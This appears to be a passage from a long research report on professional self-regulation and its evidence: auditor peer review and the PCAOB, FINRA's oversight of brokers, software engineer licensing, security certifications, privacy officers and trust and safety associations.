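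Reviewers gave harsher opinions when they competed with the firm under review, for example because their offices were within 50 miles of each other. It seems more likely that reviewers without a competing interest were too lenient than that rivals exaggerated faults to win clients, because none of the reviewed firms disputed the findings when they wrote to the AICPA afterwards. If so, a weak firm could improve its chances of a favorable opinion by choosing a reviewer from another city.

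Some firms without SEC-registered clients joined the scheme voluntarily, and they received better opinions than firms that had to join. In Responsible Care, by contrast, the firms that volunteered polluted more than average. One likely reason is that the AICPA published its reviewers' opinions, so a firm that did poor work risked a bad public opinion by joining.

### How Canadian accountants became business advisers

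The consulting fees that Andersen earned from Enron reflected a change in what accountants thought their job was. In *Theorizing Change*, Greenwood, Suddaby and Hinings (2002) traced this change in Alberta, Canada, from 1977 to 1997. They interviewed 25 people and read two decades of reports, minutes and advertisements from the national and provincial institutes of chartered accountants, both of which had compulsory membership.

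In 1977 the provincial institute offered 107 days of professional courses, all but perhaps one of them on accounting. Four years later a committee set up by a partner in one of the largest firms recommended that accountants practise alongside consultants and other professionals. Its chairman recalled that the report "sank without a trace". The committee described an opportunity but gave smaller firms no reason to think anything was wrong.

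In 1986 a national committee, with four of its ten members from the largest firms, warned that the whole profession faced fundamental change. It reassured smaller firms by calling accounting the "core" of the profession and placing newer services around the edge. But in a survey for the provincial institute's 1989 report, 53% of respondents agreed that competition might be overriding professional standards such as independence. Both institutes had still endorsed the accountant as a broad business adviser by 1997.

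The institutes rarely mentioned profit. At first they argued that clients needed the new services and that a profession devoted to service should provide them. By 1996 they were defining accountants by their objectivity and expertise rather than by their knowledge of accounts, so those values, once a reason to concentrate on the audit, could justify advice on almost anything.

The institutes were following their largest members. One managing partner told Greenwood and colleagues that if the biggest firms chose a direction, "the Association has to follow". Those firms employed 68% of the accountants in public practice, although their share of seats on the national board fell from 44% in 1990 to 26% in 1998. The firms could have ignored the institutes, but the researchers suggest that an association's support made the firms' case look less self-serving to governments.

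Documents are good evidence of how the institutes justified the change, but weaker evidence that their approval altered what firms did, because the largest firms had already made it. Opposition was also mild, since small practices could keep preparing tax returns whatever the large firms sold. An association might find it harder to follow its largest members if its smaller ones stood to lose.

### From Enron to public inspection

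Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. Its auditor, Andersen, had just received a clean peer review from Deloitte, another of the largest firms. In May 2002, GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002) was still reviewing progress on recommendations to strengthen self-regulation. The telecoms company WorldCom then admitted to a larger accounting fraud, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July.

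The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that registers, inspects and punishes the auditors of public companies. Audit firms can no longer choose their own inspectors. The SEC appoints the board's members, approves its budget and hears appeals. The Act also barred auditors from selling many consulting services to companies they audit, which limited the business-adviser model. It made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, instead of the executives whose figures the auditor checks, though the client still pays for the audit.

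According to Lennox and Pittman (2010), the PCAOB used the AICPA's peer review reports to find weaker firms for its first inspections. Many audit firms left the peer review programme once those inspections began. Lennox and Pittman also found that clients did not respond to PCAOB reports as they had to peer review opinions. Although the PCAOB had stronger powers than the peer reviewers, its reports gave clients less information for choosing a firm. They list faults in particular audits but give no overall verdict, and by law the board keeps its criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

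Inspection by a public body can also be corrupted. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over its use of stolen lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG got the lists through former PCAOB staff it had hired, and used the lists to revise its files before the inspectors arrived.

### Did inspection improve audits?

Some auditors were not inspected by the PCAOB for reasons unrelated to their work, which gives researchers a natural experiment. Foreign companies listed in the United States often use auditors at home, but China and, for a time, several European countries refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors in these countries with foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report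 serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also seemed to make fewer accounting choices that make profits look better.

Governments that exclude foreign inspectors may also enforce accounting rules less strictly, which could explain some of this difference. Auditors who fear inspection may also issue more warnings only to protect themselves, so more warnings do not necessarily mean better audits.

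DeFond and Lennox (2017) dealt with both problems in *Do PCAOB inspections improve the quality of internal control audits?* American auditors must say whether a large company's internal controls, such as its checks on who can approve a payment, are good enough to prevent errors in its accounts. DeFond and Lennox compared each audit firm with its own record over several years. When inspectors criticised more of a firm's internal control audits, the firm later judged more clients' controls inadequate. The additional clients included some whose accounts did contain errors at the time, so the auditors were not just being cautious. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that firms did more work and that clients paid for it.

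Inspection can also raise average audit quality by driving bad auditors out. In *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011), DeFond and Lennox report that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 SEC-registered clients left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. These auditors had worse inspection and peer review records than those that stayed. Their former clients were more likely to receive a warning from the next auditor that the company might not survive.

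The evidence that inspection changes conduct is stronger in auditing than in hospital accreditation, because the improvements continued after the inspectors left. But all of these studies use indirect signs of quality, and none can measure how many frauds better audits prevented.

### The PCAOB in late 2026

The law protects the PCAOB from the firms it inspects, but not from the government. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have moved the board's duties to the SEC. The vote was 215 to 214, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*. The plan stalled in June, when a Senate official ruled that it needed 60 votes, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into Byrd Rule Wall in Senate* (2025).

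The SEC could change the board itself without a vote in Congress. The board's chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July 2025 after the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, asked her to (JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). The SEC then approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the chair's pay by 52%, according to congressional testimony by Atkins (2026). Public companies and broker-dealers fund the board, as CFO Dive notes, so the budget cut saved them money and did not reduce government spending.

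The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent 40 years at the audit firm Ernst & Young, now EY (Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*). That experience should help him understand how firms respond to inspectors. Critics of self-regulation might say it could also lead him to see inspections as the firms do.

Logothetis wants inspections to concentrate more on audit firms' quality control systems (*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*). This is closer to what the AICPA's peer reviewers examined, and it carries the risk that a firm could pass by having a system and following it, as happened with certification in the chemical industry. A speaker in the PCAOB's *Confidence in the Capital Markets* supported more attention to quality control but hesitated to abandon the existing reviews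 of individual audits, in case they had done the most good. The two approaches can be combined. Logothetis has said that using firms' own assessments to find risky clients could let the board inspect more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026).

A new quality control standard, QC 1000, is due to take effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*). In June the PCAOB proposed to drop some of the rules it had adopted in 2024, including one requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Dropping this check while relying more on firms' own assessments seems unwise unless the PCAOB's inspectors test those assessments thoroughly.

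In August the PCAOB published better inspection results for the six largest audit firms (Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). The improvement could reflect better audits, easier cases or more lenient inspectors. The same month, the board announced that it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate, which was meant to represent people who depend on audits but do not choose the auditor (Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

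By late November the board had adopted a plan for 2026 to 2030 and a budget of $350 million for 2027, which the SEC must still approve. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, reports that enforcement will focus on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. One argument for this focus is that about 27% of enforcement orders between January 2022 and March 2025 dealt with "traffic violations", such as failures to file required reports, according to one board member's statement in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*. But a careless audit does not always cause a loss, and a regulator that waits for a loss acts only after investors have been harmed.

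### FINRA: a private body that can end a career

American stockbrokers kept more power to regulate themselves than auditors did. Federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which took its present form in 2007. It oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 individuals. Member firms fund it, but its board has more public representatives than industry ones.

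Before dealing with customers, a broker must pass FINRA's exams and register through an employer. The employer must report certain events, including customer complaints and dismissals over alleged misconduct, and most of these appear on BrokerCheck, a free public website. FINRA staff examine firms and can bring charges that lead to fines, suspensions or, in serious cases, a permanent bar on working for any member firm. Expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

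Compulsory membership gives FINRA the power that Responsible Care lacked, which helps explain why some proposals for AI bodies use FINRA as a model. The table compares FINRA with the two systems for auditors.

| Question | AICPA peer review | PCAOB | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can firms stay outside? | Not if they audited SEC-registered companies | Not if they audit public companies | Not if they sell securities to the public, with few exceptions |
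| Who inspects? | Usually an audit firm chosen by the firm under review | The board's staff | FINRA's staff |
| Who learns the result? | Anyone who asked for the opinion | The public, except for quality control faults fixed within a year | The public, for discipline and many complaints |
| What is the penalty? | Mainly lost clients | Fines, suspension or loss of registration | Fines, suspension, a bar or expulsion |
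| Which outside power backs it? | The SEC, at a distance | The SEC | The SEC |

### Where brokers go after misconduct

FINRA publishes individual records through BrokerCheck, so researchers can follow brokers from one employer to the next. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) uses these records for 2005 to 2015. About 7% of advisers, the paper's term for anyone registered with FINRA, had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%. Those with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

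Employers did respond to misconduct, and about half of the advisers involved lost or left their jobs afterwards, compared with about a fifth of other advisers in a normal year. But 44% of those who left found work at another firm in the industry within a year, not far below the 52% for departing advisers with clean records. Roughly 72 of every 100 advisers with new misconduct were therefore still working in the industry a year later, about 50 at the same firm and 22 at another.

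The firms that hired them tended to already employ more people with misconduct records, much as Georgia's prisons hired doctors whom other employers avoided. Misconduct was also more common in places with many elderly or less educated customers, who may be less likely to look up a broker. Public records thus helped careful employers and customers, but the remaining risk fell on people less able to protect themselves.

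The figures may overstate or understate misconduct. They include customer complaints that ended in a settlement, and a firm may settle a weak complaint because fighting it would cost more. But many victims never complain, and brokers can ask arbitrators to remove complaints from their records. Neither problem easily explains why past offenders were so much more likely to offend again.

FINRA could bar more brokers with records of misconduct. That would protect customers, but it would also end some careers over a single disputed complaint. A less drastic option is to make firms that employ many such brokers set aside extra money for future claims, which gives the firms a reason to supervise these brokers or stop hiring them. FINRA adopted a rule along these lines in 2021.

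### What an ethics exam can add

People take licensing exams before they have a disciplinary record. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter studied an exam that state regulators write and FINRA administers. In 2010, the share of its questions on rules and ethics fell from 80% to 50%. The researchers linked the earlier version, which covered more ethics, to about a quarter less misconduct.

The benefit is modest in absolute terms. Egan and colleagues found new misconduct among about 0.6% of advisers a year. If that rate applied to the people who took the exam, cutting it by a quarter would prevent about 1.5 cases a year for every 1,000 advisers. That would still justify a few dozen exam questions.

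An exam can help only if people take it honestly. In 2022 EY paid a $100 million penalty because many of its auditors had cheated on the ethics exams that accountants must pass to obtain or keep their licences, and because it had misled the SEC about the cheating. An employer that tolerates such cheating undermines what the exam is meant to teach its recruits.

### For and against self-regulation under a public regulator

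FINRA's defenders can point out that the industry pays for thousands of staff whom taxpayers would otherwise have to fund. A private body can also enforce standards too vague for a criminal court. One FINRA rule covers unfair dealing that legislators did not anticipate, because it requires members to observe "high standards of commercial honor". FINRA also sets its own budget, so it is less exposed than the PCAOB to a change of government.

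The case against self-regulation rests partly on who has influence. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, was a prominent broker who had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor. The problem was less sinister in the Canadian institutes, where honest committee members came to believe that what suited the largest firms was good for the profession. Giving public members a majority on the board may help, but they often depend on industry experts to explain what a rule would do.

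Handing oversight to government does not guarantee better results. The SEC received detailed warnings about Madoff for years and failed to act on them. FINRA examiners visited his brokerage regularly but had little authority over his investment advisory business, where the fraud took place.

An outside regulator is also not enough to make self-regulation work. The SEC backed the AICPA's peer review much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs INPO. But an accident at one company's reactor threatens every reactor operator, whereas Andersen's rivals took over its clients when it collapsed. Auditors therefore had less reason than reactor operators to insist that their competitors improve. FINRA relies less on shared interests because its own staff inspect firms and it can penalize them itself.

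A federal appeals court limited those powers in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), ruling that FINRA could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court was concerned that a private body might destroy a business without the government's agreement. The review protects firms from a mistaken or self-interested expulsion, but a dishonest firm may be able to keep dealing with customers while it waits.

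## Software, security and privacy staff since 1968

No body with FINRA's powers regulates the people who write software for banks, cars and pacemakers. Software engineers, security specialists and privacy officers often work for the same companies, but their professions developed differently. Most American software engineers have never held a licence. Security staff have certificates that customers ask for, and privacy staff have a professional association and, in Europe, a legally protected post.

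### The licence that few software engineers wanted

In October 1968 about 50 computing experts met in the German town of Garmisch to discuss the problems of producing reliable software. The organisers used the phrase "software engineering" because it was "provocative", according to The Register's *Cold War comfort on software engineering's birthday* (2008). It implied that programmers should work with the same kind of theory and discipline as other engineers. Thirty years later, Texas decided that some programmers should also have an engineering licence.

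Since 1937, Texas had required anyone who used "engineer" as a professional title to hold a licence. In June 1998 its engineering board added software engineering to the fields it licensed, and people with at least 12 or 16 years' experience, depending on their degree, could skip the exams. Don Bagert, the first person to obtain the software engineering licence, counted 44 holders in May 2002 in *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers* (Communications of the ACM).

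The Texas board asked the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Computer Society of the IEEE, an engineers' association, for help with an exam. The two professional associations had been working together since 1993 on a code of ethics and a list of what software engineers should know. ACM's council declared in May 1999 that licensing was premature. In June 2000 ACM withdrew from the joint committee, which it thought had become too concerned with licensing, according to its account in Communications of the ACM.

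ACM objected to licensing mainly because nobody knew how to test whether a person could write safe software. Its council wrote in *Not Now, Not Like This*, published in Communications of the ACM, that "We do not have building codes for programs". A boiler inspector could measure a steel plate against the mechanical engineers' code, but software had no equivalent. A licence would therefore have given the public an assurance that the profession could not back up. The council also suspected that bodies funded by licence fees saw software engineers as a growing market.

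An ACM task force led by John Knight and Nancy Leveson added that the law would not cover most of the people it was meant for, because nearly all states exempted engineers employed by companies, and companies produced almost all safety-critical software (*Communications of the ACM*'s *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*). Candidates would also have to take a general exam on subjects such as chemistry and thermodynamics, which would leave them less time for computer science.

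The task force also worried that a licence would expose programmers to lawsuits. Courts had refused to hold them liable for malpractice because programming was not a licensed profession, and malpractice insurance cost up to $50,000 a year in some professions. This is a good reason for programmers to oppose a licence but a weaker one for everyone else, since people harmed by faulty software might benefit from being able to sue.

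Supporters of licensing, including IEEE and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), pointed out that software already ran traffic signals and the electricity grid. Phillip Laplante, who chaired the committee that wrote the exam, opposed licensing until 2005 but changed his mind, partly because he had read about the equally bitter history of medical licensing. In *Licensing Professional Software Engineers*, published in Communications of the ACM, he argued that only a very small percentage of software professionals would need a licence, and that if their associations refused to help, lawyers and engineers from other fields would write the rules. He thought even fluid mechanics could be useful to someone programming a water treatment plant.

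Texas stopped licensing engineers on experience alone in 2006. According to NCEES, the national council that runs engineering exams, this effectively closed licensing to software engineers until they had their own exam. Twelve people took the first one in April 2013, and six passed. Over five sittings, the exam had 81 candidates. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time takers, compared with 55 in naval architecture and marine engineering and 317 in chemical engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). The council dropped the exam after April 2019.

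Before the launch, NCEES had cited a survey in which two-thirds of software engineers employed in the industry supported a licensing exam. But taking the exam required months of study for a credential that most employers did not need. Tim Miller, the council's director of exam services, said it was hard to attract candidates when state boards were not regulating the field.

Two professors at Rice University in Texas, who had been sceptical of licensing from the start, reported after four years that it had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative" (Communications of the ACM's *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*). No student had asked them about it, but they had renamed their software engineering course "software construction".

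The exam's failure supports ACM's prediction that licensing would reach few of the people who mattered, but it does not show that a compulsory licence would have been useless. States could have required a licensed engineer to approve the software in a pacemaker, as they do for road designs. But the midwifery laws relied on simple hygiene lessons that were known to prevent infection, and ACM reasonably argued that software engineers had not agreed on anything comparable.

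In Canada, the Association of Professional Engineers and Geoscientists of Alberta (APEGA) took two companies, Getty Images and Jobber, to court over the title "engineer". In November 2023 the provincial government exempted the title "software engineer", so people could use it without an engineering licence (APEGA, *Notification of Changes to the Engineering and Geoscience Professions Act*, 2023). A court then ruled APEGA's appeal moot, although APEGA (2024) stresses that the exemption covers no other engineering title.

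### Testing ACM's code of ethics

ACM had no licence to revoke, so it had to rely largely on persuasion. It adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and in 2018 published the first update since 1992. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether reading the code changed what developers said they would do.

Researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. They asked everyone to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. A random half was told that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The other half was told that it was based on the ACM code and saw a short version, with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 scenarios, some adapted from dilemmas that developers had posted online, and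 for each one chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

The ACM code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software hid a car's pollution during official tests. In that scenario, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code said they would write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not. Fewer than half of the professionals were familiar with ACM before the study.

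The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. With groups of 49 and 56, the shares choosing an answer would have to differ by roughly 19 percentage points to be statistically significant, and by more after the correction for testing 11 scenarios. McNamara and colleagues also measured intentions rather than actions, and real dilemmas usually offer more than two choices. The comparison group had been told that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested what the code added to that message. It did not test whether a code helps an employee who objects to an order and wants something to cite to a manager.

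Briefly reading a code may also do less than studying for an ethics exam, which Kowaleski and colleagues linked to less misconduct among investment advisers. Knowing a real case may help too. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them had chosen to write the cheating software. But students who follow such news may already care more about ethics, so knowing about the case may not explain their choice.

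### How card companies made shops obtain certificates

Security standards gained force through contracts. Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies set up a council that maintains a security standard for everyone who handles card data. The standard has 12 main requirements, including some on access to data and network security. A shop needs an account with a bank to accept cards, and the bank requires evidence that the shop complies. The bank must satisfy the card companies to keep its membership. A shop that doesn't comply can therefore lose its ability to take card payments, even if it hasn't broken any law.

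Other certificates also came to matter because buyers asked for them. From the mid-2000s the US Department of Defense required staff and contractors in many security posts to hold approved certificates, such as the CISSP from ISC2, an association of security professionals. Companies that buy cloud software often ask the supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the supplier's controls against criteria from the AICPA, the accountants' association. ISACA, an association that has long certified information systems auditors, now certifies AI auditors too.

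A customer's demand ensures that a supplier gets a certificate, but the certificate means little if the check behind it is poor. Under the card standard, shops generally fill in a self-assessment questionnaire and pass a remote scan every quarter. Only those with at least a million transactions a year may also need an on-site inspection. The shop pays for the scan and chooses the scanning company from an approved list, which had 97 companies in April 2019. Like a company choosing its auditor, the shop has little reason to prefer a strict scanner.

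Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scans by building an online shop with 35 deliberate security flaws. A remote scan could in principle detect 29 of them, and the rules required a shop to fix 26 of those to pass. The researchers ordered scans from six services, four of them on the approved list, then fixed only what each service demanded and asked for another scan.

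The approved services found between 16 and 21 of the 29 flaws. All six eventually certified a site that still had serious flaws. For example, each passed a shop that sent sensitive information over an unencrypted connection, and none noticed that an attacker could type database commands into its login form. The weakest service, which was not on the approved list, left 25 flaws in place.

The researchers then ran a gentler scan of 1,203 real online shops and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them from compliant status. Six services are a small sample, and Rahaman and colleagues did not test the on-site inspections. But inspections do not guarantee security either. The American retail chain Target had been marked as compliant when thieves took the details of 40 million payment cards in 2013.

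A violation is a weakness, but many weak sites are never breached. Evidence on breaches is poor. Prince (2010), in *Verizon*, reported that organisations that had suffered a breach were 50% less likely than Verizon's ordinary clients to comply with the card standard. But Verizon sold compliance services, and investigators who know that thieves got in are more likely to find something wrong. In a 2011 survey reported by Dark Reading, 64% of compliant organisations said they had suffered no card data breach in two years, compared with 38% of non-compliant ones. A security company paid for the survey, and organisations that take security seriously may both comply and suffer fewer breaches.

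The best study of breaches concerns security spending instead of certificates. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, followed more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and recorded 938 breaches. Security spending reduced breaches over time only in hospitals the researchers classed as substantive adopters, meaning those that had built new technology into their daily work.

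This fits the idea that a security tool does little if staff ignore it, but the support is weaker than it first appears. Angst and colleagues did not observe whether staff used the tools. They inferred the two classes from how each hospital's breach risk changed over the years and from traits such as its size and age. A hospital could therefore be classed as "symbolic" partly because its spending did not seem to help.

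### Why new associations tend to suit employers

Certificates that a firm can obtain without much disruption appeal to employers, and associations of newer occupations often end up offering something similar. *Organizational dominance and the rise of corporate professionalism* (Kirkpatrick, Muzio and colleagues, 2023) traces how this happened in British management consultancy between 1956 and 2007.

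Management consulting had two associations. Four large firms founded the Management Consultants Association in 1956, partly to avoid government regulation, and it applied strict rules in its early years. In 1967 it refused to admit Arthur Andersen because too few of the firm's consultants had enough experience. The Institute of Management Consultants, founded in 1962 for individuals, introduced a compulsory entrance exam in 1980.

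The large firms objected that the exam would interfere with their own training, and the institute suspended it after two years. By then the firms had less use for an outside qualification, because the name of Price Waterhouse or McKinsey impressed clients. The institute's share of employed consultants fell from about 60% in the late 1960s to 7% around 2000. It responded by letting firms assess their own staff against its standards and award its certificate.

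The firms' association made similar concessions. It relaxed its entry rules and lifted a ban on advertising. In the late 1990s it changed its ethical code to require "objective" rather than "independent" advice. One person involved explained that a consultancy tied to a software company such as Oracle could not truthfully call itself independent. IBM joined the association in 1997.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues blame a lack of government support, which left both associations dependent on large employers. The two also competed for the same firms, so when one lowered its standards the other soon followed. The evidence comes from about 4,000 pages of the associations' archives, press reports and ten interviews. The explanation is convincing because the associations recorded their reasons at the time, although the evidence covers only one occupation and lacks the firms' internal papers. The researchers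 cite earlier work that found that IT analysts' and project managers' associations also accommodated employers.

ACM's case is less clear. Its stand against licensing was in software companies' interest, but its published reasons were about tests, exemptions and liability, and do not show that companies had pressured it.

### Privacy staff gain an association and a legal post

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) began in 2000, when American companies were starting to appoint chief privacy officers. It runs conferences and training, and has offered exams on privacy law and practice since 2004. It admits companies as well as individuals and takes no side on legislation, so it resembles the employer-friendly associations that Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe. Employers may value its certificates, but they can lawfully hire a privacy officer without one.

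European law strengthened the position of some of these staff. Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required a data protection officer at public authorities and at companies whose main business involves monitoring people on a large scale or processing large amounts of sensitive data, such as health records. The officer must have expert knowledge, but the law does not prescribe an exam.

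Under the GDPR, an employer may not tell its data protection officer how to carry out the role, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports to the highest level of management and deals with the regulator. These rules make it less risky for the officer to refuse a bad order, whereas a licensed employee has a reason to refuse because obeying could mean losing the licence.

This protection has limits. The officer advises on data use and monitors it but cannot veto a product. An employer can also choose someone agreeable, or give the officer another job that conflicts with the role. In 2020 the Belgian regulator fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its data protection officer also ran the compliance, risk and audit departments, and so had to judge decisions made in those departments.

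### Two accounts of what privacy officers achieve

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan gave the most favourable account of privacy officers in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). They interviewed American chief privacy officers whom others in the field had identified as leaders. A study from the early 1990s had found companies neglecting privacy until an outside threat forced them to act. The officers in the 2011 study instead described privacy as meeting customers' expectations, which went beyond following specific rules, and said they tried to influence products early in their design.

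Bamberger and Mulligan attributed the change to several pressures. The Federal Trade Commission had begun to punish companies for unfair or deceptive uses of data without defining exactly what these were, and state laws required companies to tell customers about data breaches. Executives needed someone to interpret these demands. Privacy officers learned from one another through the IAPP and other contacts, and could tell their executives what other companies were doing. In a 2015 book on five countries, Bamberger and Mulligan found the most ambitious practices in the United States and Germany, where privacy officers had more influence inside companies.

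Ari Waldman reached a much bleaker conclusion in *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) by interviewing different people: engineers and others who built technology products, and lawyers who drafted privacy notices. Many engineers thought of privacy narrowly, as giving notice or keeping data secure, and it barely affected their designs. The chief privacy officer's ideas had often not reached them.

In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman applied Edelman's theory that employers' own remedies come to define what a law requires. Companies could produce policies, assessments and records, often with software from outside vendors, and present them as proof of compliance. Waldman's book *Industry Unbound* (2021) drew on more interviews and internal documents to argue that technology companies also steered their privacy staff towards work that did not threaten data collection.

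Both accounts can be accurate, because a privacy officer may persuade the board to adopt a serious policy that the team building a mobile app never hears about. Bamberger and Mulligan chose people known for doing the job well. Like the English law firms' compliance officers, these people had an interest in describing their work as effective. Waldman's engineers were closer to the product, but they were not a random sample either, and they may not have known when a privacy officer stopped a worse design before it reached them. Neither study measured how much data companies collected before and after appointing a privacy officer.

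Facebook is one case that supports Waldman's view. A 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required the company to run a privacy programme and have an outside firm assess the programme. The accounting firm PwC judged Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017. During that period Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained its users' data, but the public did not hear the full story until 2018.

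Data collected since the GDPR took effect also suggest a good deal of symbolic compliance. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) examined consent pop-ups on 680 popular British websites. Only 11.8% met the minimum requirements that the researchers drew from European law, and many of the sites made refusing harder than accepting. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics companies, by about 15% just after the GDPR took effect, but that use had returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018.

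These findings count against the view that rules and professional staff were enough to change the industry. Neither study compared companies with and without a privacy officer, however, so they do not settle what the officers contributed. The European Data Protection Board came closer in a 2024 report based on more than 17,000 replies from organisations and their officers. Most of the officers seemed well qualified, but some lacked resources or independence, or were not given all the tasks the law assigns them. The report shows regulators where the post is weak, but not whether it makes customers' data safer.

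Germany may offer a better test. Companies there had to have a data protection officer if at least 10 of their staff regularly processed personal data, until the threshold was raised to 20 in 2019. Researchers could compare companies just below the new threshold with slightly larger ones, before and after the change, to see whether those that dropped their officer began to collect more data or attract more complaints. Some companies will have kept an officer voluntarily, which would make any effect look smaller, but the comparison would not rely on privacy officers' ratings of their own work.

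## Trust and safety staff on online platforms since 2016

Trust and safety staff, who set and enforce rules on conduct and content on online platforms, have a professional association, much as privacy staff have the IAPP. But they do not have to pass an exam to do the work, and few of them have the legal job protection that European data protection officers have. If a platform's owner wants looser rules and fewer people to enforce them, the association can do little except try to persuade the owner otherwise. Several owners have wanted this since 2022, so the occupation is a useful test of what such an association can achieve.

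### From company teams to a named occupation

Three eBay employees coined the term "Trust & Safety" in 2002, according to *Advancing Trust & Safety* (Evans, 2025), although *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) traces similar phrases back to 1999. At eBay, "trust" meant that a buyer could rely on a seller. Other companies built their teams piecemeal, often by moving whoever was available onto an urgent problem. American law allowed this because Section 230, passed in 1996, shields platforms from most liability for what users post and lets them remove material they object to. *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (Citron and Waldman, 2026) reports that by the mid-2010s the biggest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing trust and safety work.

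Companies rarely discussed trust and safety work in public. Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan, in *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology*, list several reasons. Publicity could endanger staff, teach abusers how to evade the rules, expose users' private affairs, or look like improper coordination between competitors. Because of this secrecy, people in the field learned from one another mostly through mentors or over coffee.

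Companies came under more pressure to explain themselves after Russian propaganda circulated on their platforms during the 2016 US presidential election. In February 2018 the law professor Eric Goldman organized a conference on content moderation at Santa Clara University in California, where company staff publicly described how they worked. A second conference followed in Washington in May.

The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) grew out of the Santa Clara meeting. Adelin Cai and Clara Tsao, who had both worked in the field, launched it in June 2020 with Goldman on the board, according to Techdirt's *Trust & Safety Professional Association Launches*. A sister organisation, the Trust & Safety Foundation, handles research and public education. Stanford University began publishing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety in 2021, and TSPA held its first annual conference, TrustCon,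 in 2022.

The Trust & Safety Professional Association promised at its launch not to lobby. The Integrity Institute, a think tank that two former Facebook employees founded in 2021, does take positions on policy. Its members work in trust and safety, which some companies call "integrity", but they speak independently of their employers. Before a Senate hearing with technology chief executives in January 2024, they prepared briefings for senators' staff and suggested questions. Such briefings give legislators knowledge they would otherwise have to get from the companies, but a company that answers a senator's question doesn't have to change anything.

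### The companies' own standard

The companies have a separate body, the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership (DTSP), which launched in February 2021. It is a trade body, because only companies that operate digital services can be full members. DTSP's head of outreach, Farzaneh Badiei, told Tews (2026), in *Building a Global Standard for Trust and Safety*, that it is an industry consortium, although eco's *topDNS Best Practice Series* (2026) describes it as a multi-stakeholder initiative.

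The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership (DTSP) wrote a framework of five commitments, on product development, governance, enforcement, improvement and transparency, with about 35 examples of good practice. In June 2025 the framework became an international standard, ISO/IEC 25389, through a procedure for adopting specifications written by outside bodies. A company first determines how thorough an assessment it needs, based on its size and the risks of its service. It then gathers information about a product, tests its own practices and writes a report.

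ISO/IEC's *Information technology — The safe framework* (2025) is for a company's internal use and does not cover public reporting. DTSP's staff present it as guidance, not a certification scheme, so no company can publicly fail it. The framework does not specify what a platform should forbid. In principle, a platform could drop its ban on racial slurs and still follow the framework, as long as it had considered the change properly and explained it to users.

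This neutrality makes sense because a dating app and a company that registers website addresses face different risks, and an industry list of forbidden speech would give a few companies great power over what people may say. The standard could still gain force later, as the boiler code did when states wrote it into law. DTSP's director, David Sullivan, said at eco's webinar that DTSP was exploring how to attach trust and safety practices to certificates that companies already obtain. Customers might then start to demand proof that a company has good procedures, though not that it enforces any particular rule.

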